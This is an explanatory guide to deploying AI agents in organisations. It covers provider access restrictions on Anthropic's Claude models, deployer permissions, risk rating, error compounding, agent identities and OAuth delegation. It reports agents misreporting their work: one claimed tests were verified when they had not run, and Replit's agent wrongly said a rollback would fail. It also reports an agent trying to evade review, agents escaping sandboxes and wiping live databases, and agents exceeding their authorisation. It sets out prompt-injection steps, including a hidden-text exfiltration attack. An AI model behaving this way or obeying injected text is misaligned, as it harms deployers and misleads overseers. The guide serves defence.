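# Deploying AI agents in an organisation: oversight, access control and providers' restricted-access conditions

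## AI agents and the two kinds of access control

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps and carries them out with limited human direction. It does this through ordinary software tools, such as a search function, a database connection or a program that edits files. *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey's yearly survey of companies (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), similarly defines agents as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow". Of the respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40 percent said their employer was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The 40 percent figure is based on 595 people's descriptions of their own firms in May and June 2026. It doesn't show how much those agents are allowed to do, and a firm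 that scales them in its IT department may have none anywhere else.

A running agent usually involves two organisations. The provider develops the model and sets the terms on which others may use it, and the deployer runs the resulting system under its own authority. Providers apply safeguards to a model's use (refusals, automated filters and monitoring). Under restricted access, they also limit some of their most capable models, or versions of them with fewer safeguards, to vetted users for approved purposes. A deployer that wants such a model must meet the provider's conditions and also run its own controls.

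### How an agent run proceeds

A run begins when a person or another program supplies a goal. The software around the model passes it the goal and a list of available tools. The model outputs a plan and then a first tool call, which is a short structured request such as "search this folder for this word". The software executes the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model uses that result to produce the next step, which may be another call, a changed plan or a final report. This loop repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a final report or the software reaches a limit on time, cost or number of steps.

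The model is therefore only one part of the agent, though press coverage often treats the two as one. Business Standard's *Claude Fable 5 explained* calls one recent model "closer to an agent-style system than a traditional AI chatbot", because its developer built it for sustained work. But the same model can also run in a chat window with no tools. The software that executes the model's tool calls, and the permissions under which that software runs, turn the model's output into actions in a company's systems.

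The example bank, an invented bank with 20,000 staff, wants agents to find, triage (rank by urgency) and patch flaws in its own software. The ambition is realistic. *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* (Kobie, 2026) describes a real bank that needed temporary staff to work through the patches. According to Cybernews' *Bank of America hires 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Mythos*, the contractors joined some 3,000 people already working in that area at the bank, and its chief executive did not specify how critical the flaws were.

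Suppose that a scan at the example bank finds a flaw in an old file-import routine in the payments service. An engineer asks a chatbot whether anything still uses the routine. The chatbot wrongly answers no, when a monthly job uses it to load salary payments for the bank's corporate customers. The engineer may accept the answer, search the code herself or ask a colleague. The error has no effect on the payments service until she changes something.

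Now the bank gives the task to an agent that can edit code and release it to the live system. The agent's goal is to close the flaw, and its plan is to look for anything that uses the routine, remove the routine if nothing does, run the tests and release the change. Its first tool call searches the payments code and finds nothing that uses the routine, because the monthly job is in a different repository (a store of code). The agent deletes the routine. The tests pass because nobody wrote one for the monthly job, so the agent releases the change and marks the ticket as fixed. On the 28th the salary file fails to load and 4,000 people go unpaid. The agent makes the same factual mistake as the chatbot, but this time no person has to believe it before it takes effect. The bank discovers the mistake from the complaints.

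The agent's own account of the run may not help much either. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* lists several shortcomings from a system card, the document in which a provider describes its tests of a model. The model had reported work as "verified end-to-end" without running it. In one case it tried to rewrite its code changes under the human operator's name to avoid a required second review. The provider found and published these cases but gave no rate, so they do not show how often a bank would encounter them. They are still reason enough to use the testing system's log, rather than the agent's closing note, as evidence that a test ran.

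### Two decisions about access

"Access control" covers two decisions. The provider decides who may use a model and for what, and the deployer decides what the agent may reach in the deployer's systems. If a manager at the example bank hears that "access has come through", this could mean that the provider has accepted the bank's application, or that the bank's security team has given the agent an account on the payments repository. Either can happen without the other. A bank may have the provider's approval but give its agent no permissions, or it may give an administrator's password to a model that anyone can buy without special approval.

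The two parties also control different things. A provider can vet the customer, write conditions into the contract and filter the model's inputs and outputs, but it usually cannot check whether the account behind a tool call opens a test database or the live ledger. The deployer controls that access through accounts, network rules and the choice of tools. It can block a deletion whatever the model outputs, but it cannot oblige the provider to serve the model.

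Firms themselves seem cautious about the access they give agents. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) cites a report by the IT company Infosys and the research firm HfS on 500 large enterprises, in which only 12 percent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Almost 60 percent said that their most advanced agents did simple, rules-based tasks. Infosys sells technology services to such enterprises, so it has an interest in how the problem is presented. Cybernews, citing Reuters, reports that US regulators are also asking banks how they monitor agents' decisions, limit agents' authority and shut agents down. Holding every approval that a provider grants would not ensure that a bank could answer these questions.

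### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, offers a clear example of access control by a provider. In April 2026 it released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it released a successor in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, and Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, date from November and keep this arrangement. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Mythos 5.2 as open to approved partners only.

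A layer of classifiers, AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse, separates the two. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that Fable 5.2 blocks penetration testing (trial attacks on a system), the writing of exploits (working code that takes advantage of a flaw) and most biology research. An older, weaker Claude model then answers instead. Using a weaker model is part of the safeguard. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5's substitute, Claude Opus 4.8, lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

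Anthropic's main argument for holding Mythos back is dual use. An engineer at the example bank who suspects a flaw wants a working exploit to prove that the flaw is real, while a thief wants the same exploit to get in. Their requests may match word for word, in which case a provider can tell them apart by knowing who is asking, but not by filtering the request alone. Anthropic adds that many adversaries stand to gain from such capabilities and will work hard to get around its filters. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also makes an argument about timing, presenting Glasswing as a window in which defenders could find and fix flaws before models of similar ability became generally available.

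The argument from timing is weaker for organisations the provider leaves out, because a head start for chosen defenders delays everyone else's access. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) notes that Glasswing at first had no Indian members, and that Nasscom, the Indian software industry's trade body, reportedly objected that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide. Anthropic extended access that June to organisations in more than 15 countries, including India. The company that decides who gets access also sells the product. Bank of America's chief executive made a related point to CNBC, saying the bank should be mindful that the people developing the software are also trying to sell it services.

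The example bank needs Mythos for less of its work than the publicity might suggest. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that customers may use that version to discover vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. The bank's team can therefore start finding flaws and drafting patches on the generally available model, and the restriction applies when it wants to prove a flaw by exploiting it. In Anthropic's early data for Fable 5, more than 95 percent of sessions ran without any substitution. That average covers every kind of user, however, and a security team would presumably trigger the filters far more often.

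### From the provider to the affected outsider

Several other parties may stand between the provider and the people affected by a model's use. One is a cloud reseller, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which offers the model through its own platform. Customers who buy through a reseller are still bound by the provider's conditions, since Anthropic applies its policies for these models on every platform that carries them. AWS warns customers that their data will leave its security boundary once they opt into the data retention Anthropic requires. When Mythos 5.2 arrived on AWS's cloud region for US government work, public bodies still had to pass Anthropic's verification, as unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports.

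A software vendor may also come between the model's provider and the organisation. Data Ingenious, an Indian company that makes an email platform, announced in November that it had gained access to Mythos 5.2 and would apply it to its own products. Its chief executive wrote that Mythos security was "now delivered to our customers". Those customers receive software that the vendor has checked, or plans to check, with the model. The Tech Portal notes that the company did not say in its statement which staff have access, what it has run so far, or which access tier it has, which determines the uses Anthropic permits. A vendor can also build the model into a tool. Claude Security, Anthropic's product for scanning code, lets customers on its Enterprise plan use Mythos 5.2 even if they have not joined the verification programme, so a bank could use a restricted model on its code without going through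 that programme's vetting.

The deployer's employees start the runs, judge the findings and approve the fixes. Some Glasswing participants reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, but Anthropic has not published how severe they were or how many the participants have repaired. Anthropic expects verification to become the bottleneck and advises IT managers to set aside more staff for it. The last party is the affected outsider, who in the bank's case is the worker whose salary did not arrive. She has no contract with Anthropic or AWS, and may have none with the bank if only her employer is its customer.

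### Four combinations of strong and weak control

Each of the two controls can be strong or weak independently of the other, which gives four cases.

| | Deployer's control strong | Deployer's control weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider's control strong** | Mistakes happen inside the permitted area; the provider may block legitimate work | A vetted organisation's agent damages or discloses things it never needed to reach |
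| **Provider's control weak** | The deployer limits its own agents, but attackers can use the same model | Misuse and accidents both go through, and one can feed the other |

Suppose the example bank passes the provider's vetting and then runs its agent on a senior developer's account, which also opens the customer database. The vetting covered the bank's identity and purpose but did not change what the account can access. Anthropic has tested how its models behave when credentials and files outside their sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) are within reach, using more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used such credentials or files in 39 percent of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Most of the tasks could not be solved without escaping the sandbox, so neither rate can be applied to ordinary work. Help Net Security adds that Mythos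 5.2 was more likely than earlier models to say it suspected it was being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Still, the rates differed about twelvefold between two models that a partner could have used under the same kind of approval.

In the reverse case, the bank keeps its agents on narrow permissions while the model is open to almost anyone, either because its developer has published it for download or because the provider's access controls have failed. Cal OES's *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, a bulletin from California's emergency services office, relays reports that three individuals gained unauthorised access to Mythos. Anthropic says it has since revoked that access. Narrow permissions on the bank's own agents do not protect it from an attacker's agent, so the bank still has to patch flaws before someone else finds them. It also needs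 its own rules against uses that a stricter provider would have blocked, such as an employee probing a supplier's website without consent.

When both controls are weak, a single malicious input can lead to an attack on a live system. Suppose an outsider sends the bank a bug report containing a line that tells the reader to write an exploit and try it on the live payments server. If an agent takes that line as an instruction, nothing stops it from writing the exploit or connecting to the server. A stronger control might have stopped it at either step, with the provider refusing to let it write the exploit or the deployer blocking the connection.

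Strong control by both the provider and the organisation is the goal, but the salary payments can still fail. The provider has approved the bank for defensive work on the bank's own code. The bank lets the agent edit only the payments repository and requires an employee to approve each release. The agent searches the repository, finds no code that uses the old routine and proposes deleting it. The employee sees the same search result and releases the change. The salary payments will then fail if they depend on the routine through code outside that repository.

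## Assessing what an agent can do in a workflow

Before an agent's first run, the example bank has to find out for itself about things like the monthly salary job, which it could not have learned about from the provider's approval or from narrow permissions. It can do so in four steps: list the agents in use, map what each one can do, rate each action by how much harm a mistake would do, and identify whose text the agents read.

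Two public documents help organisations assess what an agent can do in a workflow. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), sets out factors for judging whether a task suits an agent. IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*). The second document is the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) from OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance. It lists ten kinds of security risk and draws on input from more than 100 specialists.

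### Listing the agents in use

IMDA uses the term "agent sprawl" for the spread of agents through an organisation without central management. It recommends a single catalogue in which every agent has its own identity and a responsible person or department. Any catalogue holds only the agents somebody registered, so the bank also has to look for unregistered ones.

Employees install some agents themselves. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people use through chat programs such as Telegram and Slack, came out with limited security controls and permissive default settings. IMDA advises against installing it on a work device that holds sensitive data, but an employee who hasn't read that advice can still install it. Other agents come with software the organisation already uses, when a vendor adds an agent to its product. The drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, confines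 such agents to the vendor's own platform by default. MSD reasons that vendors test their agents less thoroughly on actions that reach into other platforms than on actions within their own.

At the example bank, the security team knows of one agent, the one that patches code. To find others, it checks expense claims for AI subscriptions, network logs for connections to model providers, and the release notes of its software suppliers. It also asks staff, and promises that nobody will get into trouble for answering. It finds two more agents. A developer runs a coding assistant on a laptop that also holds a token (which works like a password for software) for the bank's cloud account. The supplier of the bank's ticketing system has added an agent that summarises incoming bug reports.

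For each of the three agents, the team records the owner, the purpose, the model and its provider, the tools, the credentials the agent can use and the text it reads. The team switches off any agent that nobody is willing to own.

### Mapping the action space

An agent's action space is the set of tools, systems and operations it can use. IMDA separates this from autonomy, the degree to which the agent chooses its own steps. An agent that can search any file it likes but cannot change one has a lot of autonomy and a small action space. The opposite is true of an agent that can edit files and browse the web but needs a person to approve every step. The distinction matters because organisations often reduce an agent's autonomy by writing stricter instructions, and mistakenly assume they have reduced what it is able to do.

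The bank maps the action space one tool at a time. It asks whether the tool gives access to a sandbox, an internal system or an external one, whether the agent can write as well as read, and which account the tool uses. This method doesn't work for a command line, which lets the agent run almost any program on the machine, or for a computer-use tool, which lets it click and type wherever a person could. For these, the bank has to map the permissions of the account behind the tool, since the agent can do whatever that account can do.

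Credentials that an agent can reach also belong on the map. The developer's coding assistant can read files, edit them and run commands on one laptop. This means it can also read the cloud token stored there and run commands that use it, so its action space includes the bank's cloud account. Similarly, an agent that can call other agents as tools may be able to bring about anything those agents can do.

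IMDA lists five types of harmful outcome, and going through them for each system helps to turn a list of tools into a list of possible accidents:

- **Erroneous actions:** the patching agent writes a flawed patch.
- **Unauthorised actions:** it releases a patch without the consent that the bank's rules require.
- **Biased or unfair actions:** it keeps ranking flaws that affect small customers below those that affect large ones.
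- **Data breaches:** its list of unpatched flaws reaches someone outside.
- **Disruption to connected systems:** a job elsewhere stops working.

That last type would have saved the salary payments if the bank had asked the right people. For every system an agent can write to, somebody has to ask which other systems depend on it, and here the team that runs the monthly job could have answered in a minute.

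### Rating each action

In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore firm that sells automation software, replaced its own IT department's ticketing system with an agent. It first scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60 percent of tickets, such as password resets and access requests, scored as low in severity and fully reversible, and the agent handles these without an engineer. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent takes no part in the remaining 10 percent, which include releases to live systems, security changes and changes to permissions.

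The tiers are sensible, but "fully reversible" overstates what can be undone. If the agent grants access to the wrong person, an administrator can withdraw it but cannot take back files the person has already copied. Dayos audits a sample of these tickets biweekly, which might catch the error after the copying or not at all. The case study shows how a company can sort its tickets, but it gives no error rates, so readers cannot judge how well the sorting has worked.

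This is why the bank should rate detectability as well as damage and reversibility. Detectability means how soon someone would notice a mistake, and how. An undo function helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. If the bank can reverse a deletion for 48 hours but compares its records only once a week, most wrong deletions will be found too late to reverse.

For the three agents at the example bank, part of the rating might look like this:

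| Action | Damage if wrong | Can the bank undo it? | Who would notice, and when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search a repository | None directly, but a wrong result misleads later steps | Nothing to undo | Often nobody |
| Draft a patch in a separate copy of the code | Low | Yes, by discarding the copy | A reviewer or a test, the same day |
| Mark a ticket as fixed | Moderate: the flaw stays open | Yes, by reopening the ticket | The next scan, if it covers that flaw |
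| Release a change to the payments service | High | The code, within minutes; a missed payday, no | Engineers if the service crashes; otherwise customers, perhaps weeks later |
| Delete a cloud database | High | Only from a separate backup | Users, almost at once |
| Send a flaw report outside the bank | High if it goes to the wrong person | No | Possibly nobody |

The release shows that the bank has to rate a command's consequences as well as the command itself. IMDA makes a similar point about modifications that trigger obligations, such as entering into a contract. The agent can correct the record, but the other party has already relied on it.

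An action that could cause serious damage and can't be undone is best treated as high risk, however fast someone would notice it. Averaging numerical scores for damage, reversibility and detectability would let quick detection offset a loss that nobody can repair. When the bank can undo an action, detectability still matters because undoing it helps more the sooner someone notices the problem. High-risk actions should either require approval or be removed from the set of actions the agent can take.

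Changing the workflow may be easier than guarding the action. Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on where a customer's wealth came from. The agents extract figures from tax filings and company reports, then write and check the draft. They cannot start work on their own or decide whether to accept a customer, and designated employees validate the result. A tired reviewer can still miss a wrong figure in a draft, but the agent has no tool to act on it.

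### Whose text the agent reads

The ratings so far concern mistakes. A hostile outsider can also steer an agent towards its most damaging action, and all he may need is a way to put text in front of it. This is prompt injection, a term coined by the programmer Simon Willison. As Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains, language models follow instructions in whatever text they receive and cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are. An attack proceeds as follows:

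1. The attacker writes an instruction into something the agent will later read, such as an email, a web page or a bug report.
2. The agent fetches that material in the course of an ordinary task.
3. The software around the model adds the material to the model's input, next to the user's request. The model receives everything as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words), with no dependable mark of who wrote which part.
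4. The model outputs a tool call that follows the attacker's instruction.
5. The software executes the call with the agent's permissions. It has no reason to refuse, since the call is correctly formed and comes from the usual place.

The attacker doesn't need a password for the bank's systems, because the agent already has one. He also doesn't need to get the model to produce anything its provider forbids. Forwarding an email or opening a link is harmless in most contexts, so a provider's filters against dangerous requests may not flag it.

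Willison singles out a combination of three capabilities as especially dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. An attacker can hide instructions in the untrusted text that cause the agent to send out the private data. If the organisation removes any one of these capabilities, this kind of theft fails. The ability to send information out is the hardest to recognise, because even a tool that only loads an image from a web address can leak data as part of the address.

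The security company PromptArmor demonstrated a complete attack on Google's coding tool Antigravity, which Willison describes. The attackers' text was in an online integration guide, in type one pixel high. The model read the guide, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and used a browser to send them to a malicious site.

Untrusted data can reach an agent even when nobody opens an outside page, as Antigravity's user did. At the example bank, the patching agent reads only internal tickets, but the vendor's agent writes those tickets by summarising bug reports that anybody can submit. An instruction in a report can survive the summary and end up in a ticket that seems to come from inside the bank. To find such routes, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which means mapping all the workflows and following untrusted data through every system it passes. The bank marks the public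 form as untrusted, then everything the vendor's agent writes from it, then everything produced from those tickets, until it has covered every system the data reaches.

The patching agent has all three capabilities: it reads the bank's private code, receives bug reports from outsiders, and can search the web for technical documentation. The bank can't do without the code or the bug reports, so it has to remove the web search. IMDA gives nearly the same example, saying that a coding assistant with a curated set of up-to-date documentation may not need broad web search.

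Filters meant to recognise injected instructions are a weaker remedy. The typical claim is that they catch 95 percent of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 20 differently worded reports would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Willison also notes that vendors have usually fixed published attacks by closing the outward channel, but cannot do this for a customer who combines tools from several sources.

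Breaking up the combination protects against theft but not against sabotage. An agent that reads untrusted text and has write permission can take destructive actions even without an outward channel. For example, it can delete the payments code if a bug report contains an instruction to do so.

OWASP's name for an attack that changes what the agent is trying to do is agent goal hijack, and it heads the list of ten. The other categories are a useful check on whether the bank has overlooked a route:

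| OWASP category | What it could look like at the example bank |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | A bug report turns the patching agent from fixing code to copying it |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent runs a permitted clean-up command on the wrong folder |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The coding assistant uses the developer's cloud token |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A plug-in from outside the bank contains hostile code |
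| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs a script from a bug report to reproduce the flaw, and the script attacks the machine |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false note that a live server is a test server stays in the agent's memory and misleads later runs |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | The patching agent accepts a forged message as coming from the summarising agent |
| Cascading failures | One wrong entry in a list of unused routines leads several agents to delete code |
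| Human-agent trust exploitation | An employee approves a release because the agent's explanation sounds certain |
| Rogue agents | An agent keeps working outside its assigned task |

The categories overlap, and one incident can involve several. Straiker sells protection for agents, and its *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI* gives the example of a hijacked goal that leads to tool misuse and then to cascading failures, which people miss because they trust the agent's confident output. The bank should therefore not use the number of categories as a risk score. The list also covers only security risks, and several of its categories assume an attacker, but an agent can do plenty of damage even when everyone involved means well.

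### How small error rates add up

IMDA treats risk as a function of impact and likelihood. The bank's ratings cover impact. IMDA says likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task, exposure to outside systems, dependence on a vendor's agent that the organisation can't inspect, and the number of agents that interact. Complexity includes the number of steps in the task, whose effect on likelihood is easy to calculate.

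If one run of the patching agent takes 20 steps, each step is right 99 percent of the time, and an error in one step doesn't change the odds of an error in another, then all 20 steps will be right in 81.8 percent of runs (0.99^20). The other 18.2 percent will contain at least one error. At 500 runs a month, that is about 91 runs. An agent can therefore look nearly flawless in a demonstration of single steps and still produce several bad runs every working day. The 99 percent is an assumption, and the bank would have to measure the actual rate on its own tasks.

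Real errors are seldom independent. An agent that has misread how the payments service works is likely to get many steps wrong in the same run. In the extreme case, all 20 steps in a run are right or wrong together. Only 1 percent of runs, or 5 a month, then contain an error, but every step in those runs is wrong. The average is still 100 wrong steps a month, but correlation within runs concentrates them in fewer runs, with more errors in each.

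An early error can also cause later ones. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure, and later steps order too much or too little stock. If each step still has a 1 percent chance of producing the first error, 18.2 percent of runs go wrong, as before, but each of those runs contains more errors than the simple calculation implies.

Errors can also be correlated across runs. If errors were independent, the monthly total would mostly stay between about 74 and 108, and the bank could staff for it. But a fault shared by all runs, such as a search tool that covers only one repository, may do no harm for a year and then spoil every run in the month when the bank retires a set of old routines.

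Checks lower the figures, by an amount that depends on how many errors they catch:

| Assumption | Runs a month with an uncorrected error |
|---|---|
| Independent steps, no check | 91 |
| Steps fail in four groups of five, no check | 20 |
| All steps in a run fail together, no check | 5 |
| Independent steps, a check after each catches half the errors | 48 |
| Independent steps, a check after each catches nine in ten | 10 |

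The last two rows assume that somebody corrects each error as soon as the check finds it, and that the check doesn't miss the same errors as the agent. The employee who approved the deletion of the salary routine saw the same search result as the agent, so her check would have caught almost no errors of that kind. A test that loads last month's salary file would have caught the error at once, because it doesn't depend on the search.

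The damage from these flawed runs depends on whether the agent can release its change and whether the bank can reverse it. If the first 19 steps are searches, drafts and tests, and the agent stops there, the bank only has to redo some work. If the agent goes on to release the change in step 20, an error from any earlier step can reach the live service. If a check just before the release catches nine in ten of the runs that have gone wrong by then, about 9 flawed runs a month still get through, and errors in the release step itself bring the total to about 14. Most of those might crash something visible, and engineers can roll back the release in minutes, but one might stop salary payments. The bank gains more from finding out which releases it can't reverse than from raising each step's success rate from 99 to 99.5 percent.

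### Incidents in company deployments

In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a service for building software with AI, deleted live data belonging to SaaStr, a community and events business for software founders. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. SaaStr had repeatedly told it to change nothing, including eleven times in capital letters. The missing control was a separation between development and live data, which SaaStr writes it had never imagined would share a database.

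The agent also misreported the damage. Fortune (2025) reports that it told SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but he then recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive announced an automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes restrict the agent's action space and make its actions easier to reverse. Eleven warnings had already failed, so another would presumably not have helped.

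A similar accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. It was using the coding agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent found a credential mismatch while working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the agent tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume, guessing that this would affect only the copy, but it deleted the live database. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could not find records for customers who had come to collect a car, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

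PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, has published the command and its own account of the causes. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found a token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project. Railway's web dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the interface the agent used carried them out immediately. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to every deletion.

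According to early reports, the backups were gone and PocketOS was rebuilding bookings from payment records and calendars, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that the data was restored, apparently in full. Railway kept separate disaster backups, but PocketOS's founder did not know he could count on them, and his customers spent days on emergency work. A backup that nobody knows about therefore hardly makes an action reversible for the purposes of the rating table.

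Using a newer model does not eliminate this kind of accident. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed a developer's database. The backups saved only part of the data.

Three cases that made the news are weak evidence of how often such incidents happen. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* is broader and counts 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, the researchers reviewed 7,246 public incident reports from September 2023 to May 2026. Of these, 344 concerned companies and 137 involved actual damage, with deleted data in 65. The agent nearly always had access to a command line or a code repository and did not ask for confirmation before running dangerous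 commands. Cyera estimates that mandatory human confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344. However, Cyera sells data security, and its estimate assumes that the person confirming would have recognised the mistake, which did not happen at the example bank.

The published causes of agent incidents also deserve some caution. The security company Manifold examined 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that only 24 percent of them came with a full account of the root cause. AI developers' own agents also exceeded the authorisation of their tasks in 2026, according to an Indian government advisory quoted in The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*, so vetting the user does not guarantee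 that an agent will stay within its authorisation.

The example bank can test its ratings against these cases before the first run. It can search the agents' machines for forgotten tokens, as an agent might. On a copy of the system, it can use the patching agent's account to attempt a deletion that the permissions should block. It can also time a database restore from backup. If the restore takes three days, the payments service has no usable way to undo changes in the week before payday.

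## Giving agents identities and permissions

Every tool call runs under some account, and the system that receives the call checks that account's permissions, whatever the purpose of the call. The example bank must therefore decide which account each agent uses on its systems. That choice determines what an investigator can learn after an accident and how much an attacker can do after hijacking the agent through prompt injection. The model provider has separate rules on keys, sign-in and seats.

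### Three ways to let an agent log in

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it borrow an employee's login. An engineer starts the patching agent on her laptop, and it uses her password or open session. The bank could instead set up a service account, an account for software rather than a person, and let several agents and scripts share it. Or it could register the agent under its own identity and have the engineer delegate only part of her authority to it for each task.

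Suppose the agent deletes the old file-import routine, and someone looks up the deletion a month later:

| Design | What the log shows | What a hijacked agent could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | The engineer deleted the routine | Everything the engineer can open, including her email |
| Shared service account | The automation account deleted the routine | Everything that any agent or script on the account needs |
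| Own identity with delegated authority | The patching agent deleted the routine for the engineer, under ticket 4812 | What she delegated for that ticket, until the delegation expires |

When an agent uses the engineer's login, the log records its actions as hers, and nobody can tell from it which ones she took herself. In *Back to the Future*, Fisher (2026) argued on behalf of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for giving agents proper identities. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports that NIST regards shared credentials as a legal and privacy problem, as well as a security one, wherever it matters who acted, as in financial transactions. Borrowed logins can also defeat a two-person rule. If one agent writes a change under the engineer's login and another approves it under a colleague's, the log shows two people even though no person has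 looked at the change.

A shared service account shows that software acted, but not which agent acted or for whom. Its permissions tend to grow, because each new script needs something extra and people are reluctant to remove permissions that an older one might still use. The account also usually depends on a long-lived key. NIST warns that such keys can end up as plain text in configuration files and logs, where an agent may find them and widen its own access. PocketOS lost its database through such a token. If the bank disables the account after an incident, it also stops every other program that uses the account.

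Giving an agent its own identity lets the log show which actions were the agent's, but doesn't by itself limit the damage it can do. An agent with an administrator's permissions can still be destructive, even if every action is logged accurately. The authority delegated to the agent sets the limits, and the services it calls have to be able to check that authority. A bank, for example, will have old systems that accept only a username and password. It can put a gateway in front of them that checks the agent's authority, adds the password itself and records the names of both the agent and whoever it is acting for. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research in this area, describes several designs that keep credentials away from the agent in this way.

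The developer's coding assistant is harder to fix, because an agent on a laptop normally runs with all the permissions of the person logged in. NIST doesn't expect people to stop using local agents, and suggests confining them in a strict container (a sealed-off part of the machine). At the bank, the container would hold the code but not the cloud token.

### Delegation with tokens

The usual way to delegate authority to software is OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to a service without giving it her password. For the patching agent it works roughly like this:

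1. The agent's software sends the engineer to the bank's sign-in service, with a list of the permissions it wants. OAuth calls these scopes, and one might be "read the payments code".
2. The engineer signs in and agrees to the list. The agent never receives her password.
3. The sign-in service issues an access token, which stands for her consent, the scopes and an expiry time.
4. The agent's software attaches the token to each request. The code repository checks that the token is genuine, current and sufficient for the request, and then applies its own rules.

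The software has to keep the token out of the model's input, since anything the model can read it can also repeat.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, bases its authorisation on OAuth 2.1. This version issues tokens more securely than OAuth 2.0, but *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out that it handles delegation and scopes in the same way as the older version. Under MCP's specification, a tool server must accept only tokens meant for that server and may not pass them on to another service. Without these rules, a careless or hostile tool could use the agent's token elsewhere. The specification covers tool servers that an agent reaches over the web. A tool on the developer's laptop typically uses whatever credentials the machine provides, so the bank can't assume that tokens are checked just because an agent uses MCP.

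Tokens have limits that matter more for agents than for ordinary programs. Their contents stay fixed after issue, while an agent's plan and the circumstances may change. Their scopes are also often broad. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one particular summary only to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a token for "send mail", which the mail service would accept for any message to anyone. The restriction is lost even though each component works properly. To prevent this, either the token must state the recipient and content, or something must check them before the request reaches the mail service.

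Newer standards, including three listed in NIST's post, address parts of the problem. Rich Authorization Requests can describe a permission in more detail than a scope can, and Transaction Tokens pass the context of an authorisation along a chain of calls. DPoP makes a stolen token harder to use by tying it to the program that received it. The bank would still have to decide what the detailed permissions should allow.

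### One request from the engineer to the repository

Suppose the engineer asks the patching agent to close ticket 4812, the flaw in the file-import routine. To find out what uses the routine, the patching agent asks a search agent, which queries the code repository, the service in this chain. In the earlier accident, the search covered only the payments code and missed the monthly salary job. This time the engineer includes the repository for scheduled jobs, with read-only access.

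| Hand-over | Authority that passes | When it expires | How the bank can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer to patching agent | Read both repositories; write drafts in the payments code | When the ticket closes, or after eight hours | The engineer or the security team withdraws the delegation |
| Patching agent to search agent | Read both repositories; no further delegation | After 30 minutes | The patching agent withdraws it, or it falls with the engineer's delegation |
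| Search agent to repository | Run this search on these two repositories | After five minutes | The repository refuses the token and drops any queued search |

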